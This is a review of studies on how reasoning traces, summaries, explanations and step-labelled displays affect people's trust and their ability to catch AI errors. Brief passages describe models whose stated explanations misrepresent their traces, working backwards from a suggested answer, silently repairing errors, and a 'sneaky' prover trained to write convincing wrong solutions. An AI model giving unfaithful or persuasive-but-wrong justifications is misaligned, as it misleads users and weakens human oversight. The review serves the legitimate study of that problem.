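The full-trace group did significantly worse than the other two groups. The summary group did about as well as the group that saw only answers. All three groups beat the AI's score of five, so people were not simply copying its answers. But the experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the AI's help improved their scores.

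Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more and rated it as more interesting and exciting to use. After each problem, these two groups also rated their confidence in the AI's answer. Their confidence averaged 78% with full traces and 77% with summaries, although the AI was right half the time.

Neither format improved calibration. Every group's average Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that constant 50% confidence would have given. People had only a slight sense of which of their answers were right. Their confidence was 4.7 to 6.5 percentage points higher on problems they got right than on those they got wrong, and the groups did not differ significantly. Their estimates of their total scores were only weakly related to their actual scores, although the researchers offered a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

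The full-trace group had the worst Brier score mainly because it got more problems wrong. Its members were about as confident as everyone else. If each person in a group had given the group's average confidence on every problem, the Brier scores would have been 0.272 for answers only and 0.318 for full traces, a gap of 0.046 compared with the actual gap of 0.053. The full traces seem to have made people less accurate without making them aware of it.

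Participants also described how they used the AI. In the full-trace group, 31% said it guided their reasoning or helped them decide, and 21% worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's. Another 10% found the traces a burden, and one asked the AI to "dumb it down". In the summary group, 29% compared the AI's reasoning with their own. The AI was the main source of answers for 28% of the summary group and 35% of the full-trace group. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a long trace may encourage people to hand over the task because it looks thorough. But they analysed these comments only for the two groups that saw reasoning, so it is unclear whether people who saw only answers relied on the AI just as much.

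### Whether length was the cause

The full-trace group may have done worse at solving problems for reasons other than the length of its traces. Its traces came from gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5, whose full traces aren't available. The two models had the same score on these problems, but they may have differed in how clearly they wrote, how plausible their mistakes were, and how well they handled the follow-up questions that participants could ask.

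The button is another difference. Withholding an answer can encourage people to think for themselves, as Fernandes and colleagues intended. They argue that the button should therefore have helped the full-trace group, which would make the group's low score more striking. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The button could have lowered some participants' scores if they skipped it and tried to work out the answer from a long and confusing trace.

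The safest reading is that this combination of a small model, a long trace and a hidden answer led to lower scores. The result may reflect what happens when people use an open-weight model that displays everything it writes, but it doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI revealed GPT-5's traces.

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is more reliable, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answer without pressing a button. The summary raised trust by 0.22 points on a five-point scale but did not raise scores. The summary group took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the answer-only group, although some of the difference must come from extra questions about the reasoning after each problem.

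For this comparison, Fernandes and colleagues report total scores without separating the problems that the AI got right from those it got wrong, so a change in over-reliance could have cancelled out a change in under-reliance. Given the rise in trust, people may have accepted more correct and incorrect answers alike, but the total scores don't show whether they did.

### The fluency explanation

Fernandes and colleagues attribute their results to processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. Psychologists have found that people often mistake this ease for understanding, so someone who reads a clear, confident explanation may feel that they have grasped a problem when they have only followed someone else's account of it. On this view, a well-written trace makes the exchange with the AI feel good, which people take as a sign that they are doing well, so they stop checking.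 The content of the trace would hardly matter, and Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier research in which even explanations with no real information affected people's trust in a system.

The study tested this with a mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. The effect was overestimation, a person's estimated score minus their real score. The possible intermediate factors were trust in the AI and "hedonic appeal", the questionnaire's measure of interest, excitement and novelty.

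Both kinds of trace raised hedonic appeal by 0.45 standard deviations. Among people in the same group with equal trust in the AI, each standard deviation increase in hedonic appeal was associated with a 0.15 standard deviation increase in overestimation. The indirect effect of the traces on overestimation was therefore about 0.07 standard deviations (0.45 × 0.15), which was small but statistically significant. Trust had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for hedonic appeal. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that enjoyment of the exchange, more than trust in the AI, led people to overrate themselves.

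The evidence for this is fairly weak. For full traces, neither hedonic appeal nor trust explained a direct effect of 0.25 standard deviations, which was nearly four times the effect through hedonic appeal. For summaries, the two factors together explained almost all of the effect, but the summary group did not overestimate its scores significantly more than the answer-only group did, so there was little effect to explain.

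The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned people to display formats but couldn't control their enjoyment. People may have rated the AI more highly because they thought they had done well. Trust and hedonic appeal were also closely correlated (0.65), which makes their effects hard to separate.

The experiment also did not measure fluency directly. Hedonic appeal covers how interesting or novel something is, and a text can be novel without being easy to read. Some people complained about the length of the full traces, so these were apparently not easy for everyone. People may simply have enjoyed watching an AI work through a problem.

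All three groups gave nearly the same estimates of their own scores, which is the hardest result to fit with the theory. If fluent reasoning inflates people's view of their performance, those who saw it should have given higher estimates than those who saw only answers, but the estimates were 7.91 with full traces and 7.92 without. A defender of the theory could reply that the full-trace group did worse, so its estimates should have been lower, and that something kept its members from noticing. Fluency might be the reason, but people in every group judged their own scores poorly, including those who had no reasoning to read.

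Fernandes and colleagues propose two experiments. One would compare a single model's full traces with summaries of them. The other would vary how smoothly a trace reads while keeping its length the same. In the meantime, they recommend removing rhetorical flourishes and human-sounding phrases from traces. This might make a trace less persuasive, but it wouldn't restore a doubt or a faulty step that a summary had left out.

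## Short explanations written from the trace

An interface can show a new explanation that a model writes for the reader after the answer is known, instead of a summary of the trace. The two may look alike on screen, but a good summary has to match the trace. An explanation only has to make the answer understandable, which it can do even when the answer is wrong.

### How a model writes one

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had GPT-4o-mini write summaries and explanations of DeepSeek-R1's traces. For a summary, GPT-4o-mini received only the trace and had to report the key events and outcomes in under 100 words. For an explanation, it received the problem, the trace and R1's answer. The explanation prompt stated that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly and asked for a clear, concise account of the reasoning.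 The answers were correct because the researchers had discarded the incorrect ones. A product usually can't verify that an answer is right, and a model told that it is right may not look for mistakes.

Reasoning models often write their own explanation between the trace and the final answer. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which the two disagree. In one, a small Qwen model wrote in its trace that it was guessing, then gave the user a well-reasoned argument for option C. A summary of that trace could have shown that the answer was a guess.

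A model can also work backwards from an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt suggested that the answer was 4, and the model produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to 4.

### What can happen to a faulty step

The library trace arrives at 5 shelves because step 4 takes a third of 120 books instead of 90. A model that has to explain why 5 is correct might write:

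> After the children's room gets its share, the library has 90 books left. It lends 40 to the school, and the other 50 fill 5 shelves.

Every number comes from the trace, and the arithmetic is right. But the explanation leaves out "one third" and the division by 3, so the reader has to return to the problem and work out the loan to find the error.

Alternatively, the model might redo the calculation and explain that a third of 90 is 30, which leaves 60 books, enough to fill 6 shelves. This is better for a librarian who only wants to buy shelves. But anyone who opens the trace to check will find a different answer there, with no sign of which one to believe, and other users won't learn that the model made a mistake.

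In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into traces and found many silent repairs of this kind. On grade-school problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the error remained in the trace. They corrected it openly in less than 6%. In one example, the trace reached $20 but the final answer was $18.

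In the same study, only about 5% to 11% of wrong traces on unaltered grade-school problems led to a right answer, depending on the model. An explanation that justifies the trace's wrong answer is therefore probably a more common problem than one that silently corrects it.

### Ratings of clarity

Bhambri and colleagues also asked whether the best text for training a model is the text people find clearest. They used questions about events that overlap in time. Each question came with a list of facts about a person, only one or two of which were needed to answer it. They tested R1's traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries and explanations, and correct traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts.

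Each of four groups of 25 people read one kind of text. Each person saw five questions with the facts, the model's answer and the reasoning, and rated statements about the reasoning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they rated the workload from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

| Rating | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program-made trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
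| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but values such as 4.54 look more like averages. R1's traces scored significantly lower than the other texts on every measure of clarity. They also seemed more mentally demanding than the summaries and explanations. Those differences were not statistically significant, which is odd for gaps of more than 1.7 points.

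Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of text, paired with correct answers, and the results were almost the reverse of people's ratings. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the program-made traces, which people rated highest, were among the least useful. They conclude that developers should use traces to improve models but give users separately written explanations.

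That would make the text easier to read, but nobody in this study had to find a mistake, so the clarity ratings don't show whether the text helps people detect errors. Ratings can also be misleading. People thought the summaries had fewer missing steps than the traces, although a summary of under 100 words has to leave out most of a long trace. They had not seen the original, so they couldn't know what was missing. Similarly, Lim and colleagues found that the format most people chose as best for locating errors also led to the most false alarms.

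In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took 12 factual questions that most people get wrong and asked ChatGPT to justify the right answer and, separately, the wrong one. On average, the 308 participants rated the justifications 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Adding an explanation raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when the AI was right and lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% when the AI was wrong.

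Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time otherwise. The contradictions arose by chance, so those three questions may also have been easier in other ways. Still, if a model removes contradictions to make an explanation clearer, users may lose a useful sign that the answer is wrong.

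Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario and an AI's moral judgement with its reasoning, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, 39.4% of those with a missing premise or step, and 15.5% of the sound texts. This gives a d′ of about 0.75 for omissions, half the figure for contradictions. Confident wording led people to report fewer errors but made little difference to their stated trust in the AI. The explanation that drops "one third" from the library problem contains an omission, the kind of error people missed most often.

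### Arguments for and against

Showing the opposite case beside a wrong explanation can make the explanation less persuasive. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with 80 people, who each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half the claims were true. One group had no help. The other groups saw either ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, one ChatGPT explanation for the claim and one against it, or the passages with the one-sided explanation.

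| Help | Accuracy when the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people judged claims about as accurately with one-sided explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and took one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than with no help. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself.

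When people saw two explanations, one for and one against a claim, they mostly compared how convincing each was. Sometimes an explanation contradicted the position it was meant to defend. When ChatGPT had to argue against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it objected that Neptune has 14. In other cases it invented evidence. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for wins, one explanation said he was third and the other said he was fifth, and readers couldn't tell from the two texts which was true.

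The value of the second argument depends on how often the model is wrong. Assuming the rates in the table stayed the same, two-sided explanations would improve overall accuracy only if the one-sided ones were right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT's one-sided explanations were right 78% of the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, arguing both sides would cause about 13 extra mistakes per 100 claims and prevent about one. These estimates are rough because each group had only 16 people. The two-sided group also saw no verdict, so the benefit may have come from withholding ChatGPT's conclusion rather than from the opposing argument.

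A second argument could at least show users where to look in a reasoning trace. In the library problem, arguments for 5 shelves and for 6 would first differ where one divides 120 by 3 and the other divides 90. This works only if the system has a plausible second answer to argue for.

In *Show me the evidence*, a later fact-checking study by Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), people could open the evidence behind an AI's verdict. They used the evidence less when they had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is a sensible way to save effort if people can recognize bad explanations, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, bad explanations looked as good as the others.

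### Training models to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that people could judge quickly. They first trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

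The researchers then trained two models against each other in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
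3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same tricks stop working.

The aim is to satisfy two conditions, which real models only approximate. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

After the training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's. The prover gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correct answers, and the researchers call this lost accuracy a "legibility tax". These judgments are better evidence than a clarity rating because people made about 16,000 of them on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. But they worked without paper or a calculator on one kind of simple problem, so the result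 may not extend to readers with more time and harder questions.

The same training also produces a model that is good at writing subtle errors. In one late example, a sneaky solution divides 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. That rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and the remaining steps follow correctly. A reader can catch the mistake only because the solution shows the division.

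Kirchner and colleagues suggested leaving the original reasoning unchanged and training a second model to turn it into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a translator in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Their original solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. Their version of the earlier method got 22.3%. The translations generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily.

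Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, so a faithful translation can still replace every step of the solver's reasoning. When the solver is wrong, the translator in their theoretical game has to defend the wrong answer as convincingly as it can, and the method relies on the verifier to reject it. A person reading the translation would need to be as hard to fool as the verifier. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) criticizes prover-verifier games for optimizing for legible reasoning and not for true conclusions. This criticism applies to the translator, but it is not quite fair to the 2024 version of the game, which rewarded the helpful prover for being correct.

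### What an explanation has to keep

An explanation useful for checking needs to keep the premises in the words of the problem, because a paraphrase may already contain a misreading. It also needs the intermediate values and the operations that produced them, which even fluent text can leave out. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a trace can be coherent from line to line and still skip reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. Step numbers that link back to the trace would let the reader see whether the explanation has changed anything.

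An explanation of the library trace could then read:

- The library has 8 × 15 = 120 books (step 2).
- The children's room takes 30, which leaves 90 (step 3).
- The school borrows "one third of the remaining books", calculated as 120 ÷ 3 = 40 (step 4).
- This leaves 90 − 40 = 50 books, or 5 shelves (steps 5 and 6).
- Least certain: the number of books from which the school's third is taken (step 4).

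The third line puts "remaining" next to 120, so a reader can spot the error without opening the trace. None of these experiments tested an explanation in this form.

The last line would be the hardest to produce, because models' stated confidence is a poor guide to their mistakes. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. A simple classifier given the model's internal state could usually distinguish wrong traces from correct ones, but one given only the text did little better than chance. A model that writes an explanation from the text alone may therefore have little evidence of which step is weakest.

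## Cutting a trace into labelled steps

An interface can also add something like a table of contents to the full trace. Software cuts the text into steps, labels them by function and sorts them into groups with headings. Readers then open only the groups that seem worth checking. Unlike a summary, this lets them read any part of the trace, but they have to trust the headings when deciding where to look.

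### From raw text to steps

The process usually has five stages:

1. Cut the trace into pieces, such as lines, sentences or topics.
2. Label each piece by what it does, for example planning or calculating.
3. Join neighbouring pieces that belong together into a group.
4. Write a short heading for each group.
5. Link each group to the original words.

The library trace could be split into three groups: step 1 labelled "plan", steps 2 to 5 labelled "calculation", and step 6 labelled "answer". The calculation group could have the heading "Works out how many books are left for the main hall". Grouping saves little reading in a trace of six lines, but a lot in a trace of several hundred.

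*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on using several models to find faults in traces, says that most researchers cut traces at blank lines. Such a cut can land in the middle of code, a derivation or a list of cases, and some models rarely leave blank lines. Wang, Singh and colleagues cut at a blank line only if a sentence has just ended. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends cutting at every blank line because paragraphs often matched natural subgoals in a large set of solutions that people had marked step by step, but it also says that researchers have done little to test methods of cutting. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that R1's line breaks did not consistently match units of thought.

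In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) prefer to cut a trace into sentences rather than paragraphs, because a paragraph is more likely to mix several steps. But even one sentence can contain two steps. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two because it states a result and then plans a check. The instructions in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) are to start a new piece whenever the kind of thinking changes, regardless of punctuation.

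Cutting by function requires a language model, which may alter the text as it cuts. Lee and colleagues often got pieces that did not match the original, and some that were more than 10,000 characters long. They now cut the trace into paragraphs by rule, have a model divide each paragraph further, and use a program to match the pieces to the original text. The instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* provide a simple test, which is that the pieces must reproduce the trace exactly when joined in order. If they don't, the reader may be checking words that were added during cutting, or missing words that were removed.

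### Which labels to use

Researchers developed the four-phase scheme for DeepSeek-R1 by reading its traces and looking for recurring patterns. They then had GPT-4o apply the scheme to 400 traces, and inspected the results. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses categories that Alan Schoenfeld developed from recordings of people thinking aloud while solving mathematics problems, and adds one for the answer.

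Models can also help create the categories. *TRACES* (2026) asked a model to suggest labels and merged similar ones by hand, which left 13 or 14. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) derives its categories from a model's internal activity as the model writes each sentence.

| Scheme | Unit | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | Long passage | Problem definition, bloom cycle, reconstruction cycle, final decision |
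| Bogdan and colleagues | Sentence | Problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management, result consolidation, self checking, final answer |
| Li and colleagues | Sentence | Read, analyze, plan, implement, explore, verify, monitor, answer |
| Lee and colleagues | Sentence or clause | Planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection, conclusion |

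Four phases are easy to learn, but Lee and colleagues object that the scheme has no place for a short check in the middle of a longer phase. In their data, models made an average of 19.1 such local checks per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of the final answer.

Sentence labels show these checks, but a trace has too many labels to read as a list. The 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues analysed averaged 144 sentences. About 33% of the sentences were calculations and 20% were recalled facts, so a reader who opened only those two kinds would still have to read about half the trace.

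That reader would also miss some of the most influential sentences. Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue from the same point 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it, then compared the final answers. Plans and expressions of doubt tended to change the answers more than calculations did. In one trace, the problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, where it planned to convert the number to decimal first. That led it to the right answer, 19. A display for checking traces therefore needs to show the choice of method as well as the arithmetic.

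Lee and colleagues also criticize the "self checking" label because it covers everything in a checking passage, including new calculations that could be wrong. A reader who thinks the label marks only commentary might skip those calculations.

Some schemes label traces at two levels. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) has three labels for paragraphs and seven for sentences. An interface can use the smaller set for an overview and the larger set for detail, roughly as ReTrace does.

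### How ReTrace works

Felder and colleagues built ReTrace, a system with three modules. The first, the separator, cuts a DeepSeek-R1 trace at every line break and numbers the lines.

The second, the annotator, sends the numbered lines to another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini sorts them into the four phases, which ReTrace renames in plainer terms, and divides each phase into smaller groups, using 12 possible labels. The checking phase, for example, has "Pausing to Rethink", "Correction", "Re-examine", "Try Alternative" and "Abandonment". Gemini also writes a short summary of every phase and group. It identifies lines by number, and the software inserts the original text, so Gemini can't alter the trace.

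Every line must belong to exactly one group, each group must be an unbroken run of lines, and the phases always come in the same order. This makes the display predictable. But if the model rereads the problem late in the trace, Gemini can't label that passage as problem definition.

The third module, the visualizer, draws the result in one of two views:

- **Nested blocks.** Four blocks fill the screen, one for each phase. Each shows a one-sentence summary, a label and the number of steps inside. Clicking a block enlarges it and reveals its groups, and clicking a group reveals the original lines. The blocks start at the same size however long the phases are, so a separate bar chart shows the proportions.
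- **Timeline.** The phases run from left to right along a bar, and each takes up as much of the bar as its share of the steps. Summaries sit in boxes above the bar and open in the same way. The order is clearer than in the blocks, but a long phase can squeeze a short, important one into a sliver.

### The ReTrace study

Felder and colleagues tested both views against raw text with 18 people, 11 of them from computer science or engineering. Each person saw three traces, one in each format. The model calculated the years between the end of a truce in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422 in the first trace, added up the hair clips someone sold in two months in the second, and solved a logic puzzle about four houses in the third. For each trace, people described the model's strategy, looked for checks and redundant steps, and judged whether the answer was right.

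| Result (medians, except for counts of people) | Raw text | Nested blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of strategy description, from 0 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| People who found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Error in estimating the share of steps spent on checking | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Ease of the task, from 1 to 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
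| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| People who judged the answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Confidence in that judgement, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Logical soundness of the reasoning, from 1 to 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The two views gave people a better overview. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". The largest difference was in estimating the share of checking, but this result is less impressive because both views displayed the share on screen. The timeline was significantly easier to use than raw text, and the blocks significantly reduced workload. Neither view significantly changed how long people took. Felder and colleagues suggest that people spent time exploring the new displays, or that clicking cancelled out any time saved on reading.

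Eleven participants preferred the blocks, six preferred the timeline, and one preferred neither of these new views. Participants also gave the blocks a higher median rating for logical soundness than the raw text, although both contained the same reasoning. The study was small, so this difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, presenting the reasoning as blocks made it more convincing.

The study doesn't show whether ReTrace helps people catch wrong answers. Felder and colleagues don't say whether any of the three answers was wrong. They attribute the high scores to questions that were easy to verify. Participants could see the question and the answer in every format, so they could have solved the problem without the trace. If all three answers were right, accepting every answer would have earned a perfect score, and the four mistaken judgements were rejections of correct answers. If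 one was wrong, only about six people saw it in each format.

### Cuts that separate a premise from its conclusion

Suppose step 4 of the library trace took up two sentences: "The school borrows a third of the remaining books. That is 120 ÷ 3 = 40." A reader who sees both sentences can spot the error, since step 3 left 90 books. But if the interface splits them and puts the first in a closed group labelled "restatement", the reader sees only a correct division.

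To measure this, a builder could ask people to mark which earlier statements a reader needs to check each calculation, then count how often one of those statements is in a different group from the calculation. Tree and graph views draw these links. Comparing a model's cuts with human ones is easier but less informative. When Lee and colleagues did so, nearly all the mismatches were sentences that only the model or only the humans had divided, and the model divided too much about twice as often as too little. They judged that the model's cuts preserved the overall structure of the reasoning. That is reassuring for an analyst who can see the whole structure, but less so for a reader who has most of the groups closed.

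### Headings that claim too much

Like a summary, a heading can hide an error by describing what a step should have shown rather than what it shows. A reader who trusts the heading may not open the step to check it.

Felder and colleagues print sample output that contains a milder case. Betty has $50 towards a $100 wallet, and her relatives give her $15 and $30, so she needs $5 more. According to the heading for the checking phase, the model "rigorously verified" this by several methods, including algebra. But the algebra only puts the same three amounts into an equation. Although the answer is right, if the model had misread one of the gifts, the algebra would have given the same wrong answer.

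ReTrace automatically checks only the format of Gemini's output. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini may misinterpret the trace. They rely on links to the original lines as a safeguard, but these protect only readers who open them. To test the headings, a builder could insert known errors into traces and count how many headings describe the correct step instead of the faulty one. For ordinary traces, people could compare each heading with the text beneath it and count the unsupported claims.

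### Wrong or misleading labels

Researchers usually test labels by comparing a model's choices with human ones. Li and colleagues labelled 7,067 sentences by hand and tried four models on them. The best, GPT-5, agreed with the human label 86% of the time. Its kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.83. This is good enough for studying patterns across thousands of sentences, but in a single trace of 144 sentences it would mean about 20 wrong labels.

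Some labelling mistakes would be harmless. People also disagree about borderline cases, such as whether "we can use the midpoint formula" is planning or reasoning. Mistakes are damaging when they lead a reader to skip a step that needs checking, such as a calculation labelled "restatement". A builder should therefore report how many calculations and inferences receive a label that readers tend to skip, as well as the overall agreement.

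A model can also apply a label as instructed and still mislead the reader. In the wallet example, ReTrace marks several passages as "Correction" although they only repeat the sums or reread the question, without changing anything. Gemini's instructions define the label broadly enough to include "verifying specific calculations". A reader who sees only the word "Correction" would assume that the model had found and fixed a mistake. Showing people only the labels and asking what they expect the text to say would expose this problem.

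### Repeated checks that look like confirmation

Reasoning models often repeat the same reasoning several times, which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls rumination. In one of its examples, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. R1 gets the right total, 3, then goes back three times to what "half that much" refers to and reaches the same conclusion each time. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reconsiderations after a first answer left it unchanged, and that usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

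Labels can make this repetition look like evidence. If the model in the library problem recalculates 120 ÷ 3 three times, a display might show three boxes marked "verification", all with the same result. On ReTrace's timeline, the checking phase took up 88% of the bar for the question about the truce, which users could easily mistake for thoroughness. But some participants said the repeated checks and hesitations made them doubt the answer more.

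Lee and colleagues distinguish between a step that restates an earlier result and one that derives it again independently. A display could label steps the same way, but an independent derivation can still start from the same misreading of the problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* uses a crude measure of repetition, the share of five-word sequences that occur more than once. This measure misses a check that repeats the same reasoning in new words.

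A better test would be to plant an error early in a trace, let the model continue, and count how many of the passages labelled as checks confirm the wrong result. To find out how the labels affect readers, a builder could show one group a wrong answer with one check that missed the error and another group the same answer with that check repeated five times, then compare how many in each group accept the answer.

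## Step controls, colour coding and rewritten formats

Some designs aim to make each reasoning step easier to check. Step controls let readers view one step at a time, and colour coding gives each quantity its own colour wherever it appears. An interface can also rewrite the reasoning as pseudo-code, a plan followed by its execution, or a list of subproblems. In one experiment, students located errors more accurately with interfaces that combined several of these features. In another, people located errors more accurately in an ordinary chain of thought than in the plan format, even though the plan format got the most votes for most helpful.

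### How the designs work

Step controls are buttons for moving forwards and backwards through a trace, like those on a video player. In the library problem, a reader who presses "next" three times sees only step 4, beside the problem. This makes the step harder to skim past and puts "120 ÷ 3 = 40" close to the words "one third of the remaining books". But step 3, which contains the number 90, may no longer be on the screen, in which case the reader has to remember the number or go back.

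Colour coding could help with the same error. Suppose the number 120, the total number of books, is blue, and the number 90 and the words "the remaining books" in the problem are green. Step 4 then has a blue number where the reader expects a green one. However, this only works if the software assigns the colours correctly. A model that treats step 4 as right might colour its 120 green, which would hide the error.

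Pseudo-code is text laid out like a computer program but written for people to read. The library trace might become:

```
total         = 8 * 15                  120
children_room = total / 4                30
remaining     = total - children_room    90
school        = total / 3                40
main_hall     = remaining - school       50
shelves       = main_hall / 10            5
```

The names make it easier to notice that the fourth line divides `total` instead of `remaining`. But this notation is unfamiliar to some readers, and a model that rewrites the trace might silently correct the line to `remaining / 3`. An attentive reader could still notice that the corrected line gives 30, not 40.

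Writing out a plan before carrying it out separates the choice of method from the arithmetic. Here the plan might be to find the total, subtract a quarter for the children's room and a third for the school, and divide by ten. It is unclear which books the third refers to, so the plan fits both the flawed solution and the correct one. A reader who approves the plan may then check only that the solution follows it, and miss the error because the flawed solution does.

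A list of subproblems presents each step as a question with an answer, such as "How many books does the school borrow? 40." Readers can check these one at a time, but this example leaves out the word "remaining" from the original problem, so they have to go back to the problem to find the error.

Some early evidence suggests that people can usefully judge an argument in pieces. The research organization Ought (2020) broke arguments for true and false claims into trees of smaller claims. Judgements that used the smaller claims were better than judgements of the main claim alone, which were no better than chance. Ought described its analysis as exploratory.

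### The experiment by Zhou and colleagues

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared four formats in a study of 125 students, mostly undergraduates, at two US universities. Each student saw ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, all in the same format. One solution was correct, and the other nine each had a different type of deliberate error, such as a missing step, an invented fact or a wrong unit conversion. Students judged whether each solution was correct and identified the faulty step if they thought it wasn't.

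The formats were:

- **Plain text.** The problem, a written explanation and the answer.
- **Stepped text.** A written explanation that appeared one step at a time.
- **Pseudo-code.** One line per step, with a panel that kept track of each variable. Students could see the whole program and use playback buttons to run through it.
- **Graph.** Boxes for the quantities, joined by lines for the operations, with some text underneath. The steps appeared one at a time from left to right.

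The three interactive formats also had a separate panel for the problem, a summary of its key numbers, and a consistent colour for each quantity.

To keep the content the same across formats, Zhou and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet tag the facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables in each solution. A model then combined the tags with a fixed template for each format to produce 2,000 pages. One tag marked the faulty step, so the model building the pages had access to its location. Zhou and colleagues don't describe checking that every page preserved the error without drawing attention to it.

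| Result | Plain text | Stepped text | Pseudo-code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step named correctly | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

Students did significantly better with each interactive format than with plain text, both at judging solutions and at naming the faulty step. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly in how well students judged solutions, so the graph's lead there may be due to chance. The time students took did not differ significantly between any two formats.

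The accuracy scores are hard to interpret because 90% of the solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution incorrect would have scored 90%, which is higher than any group's average. Each student also saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 per format, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well.

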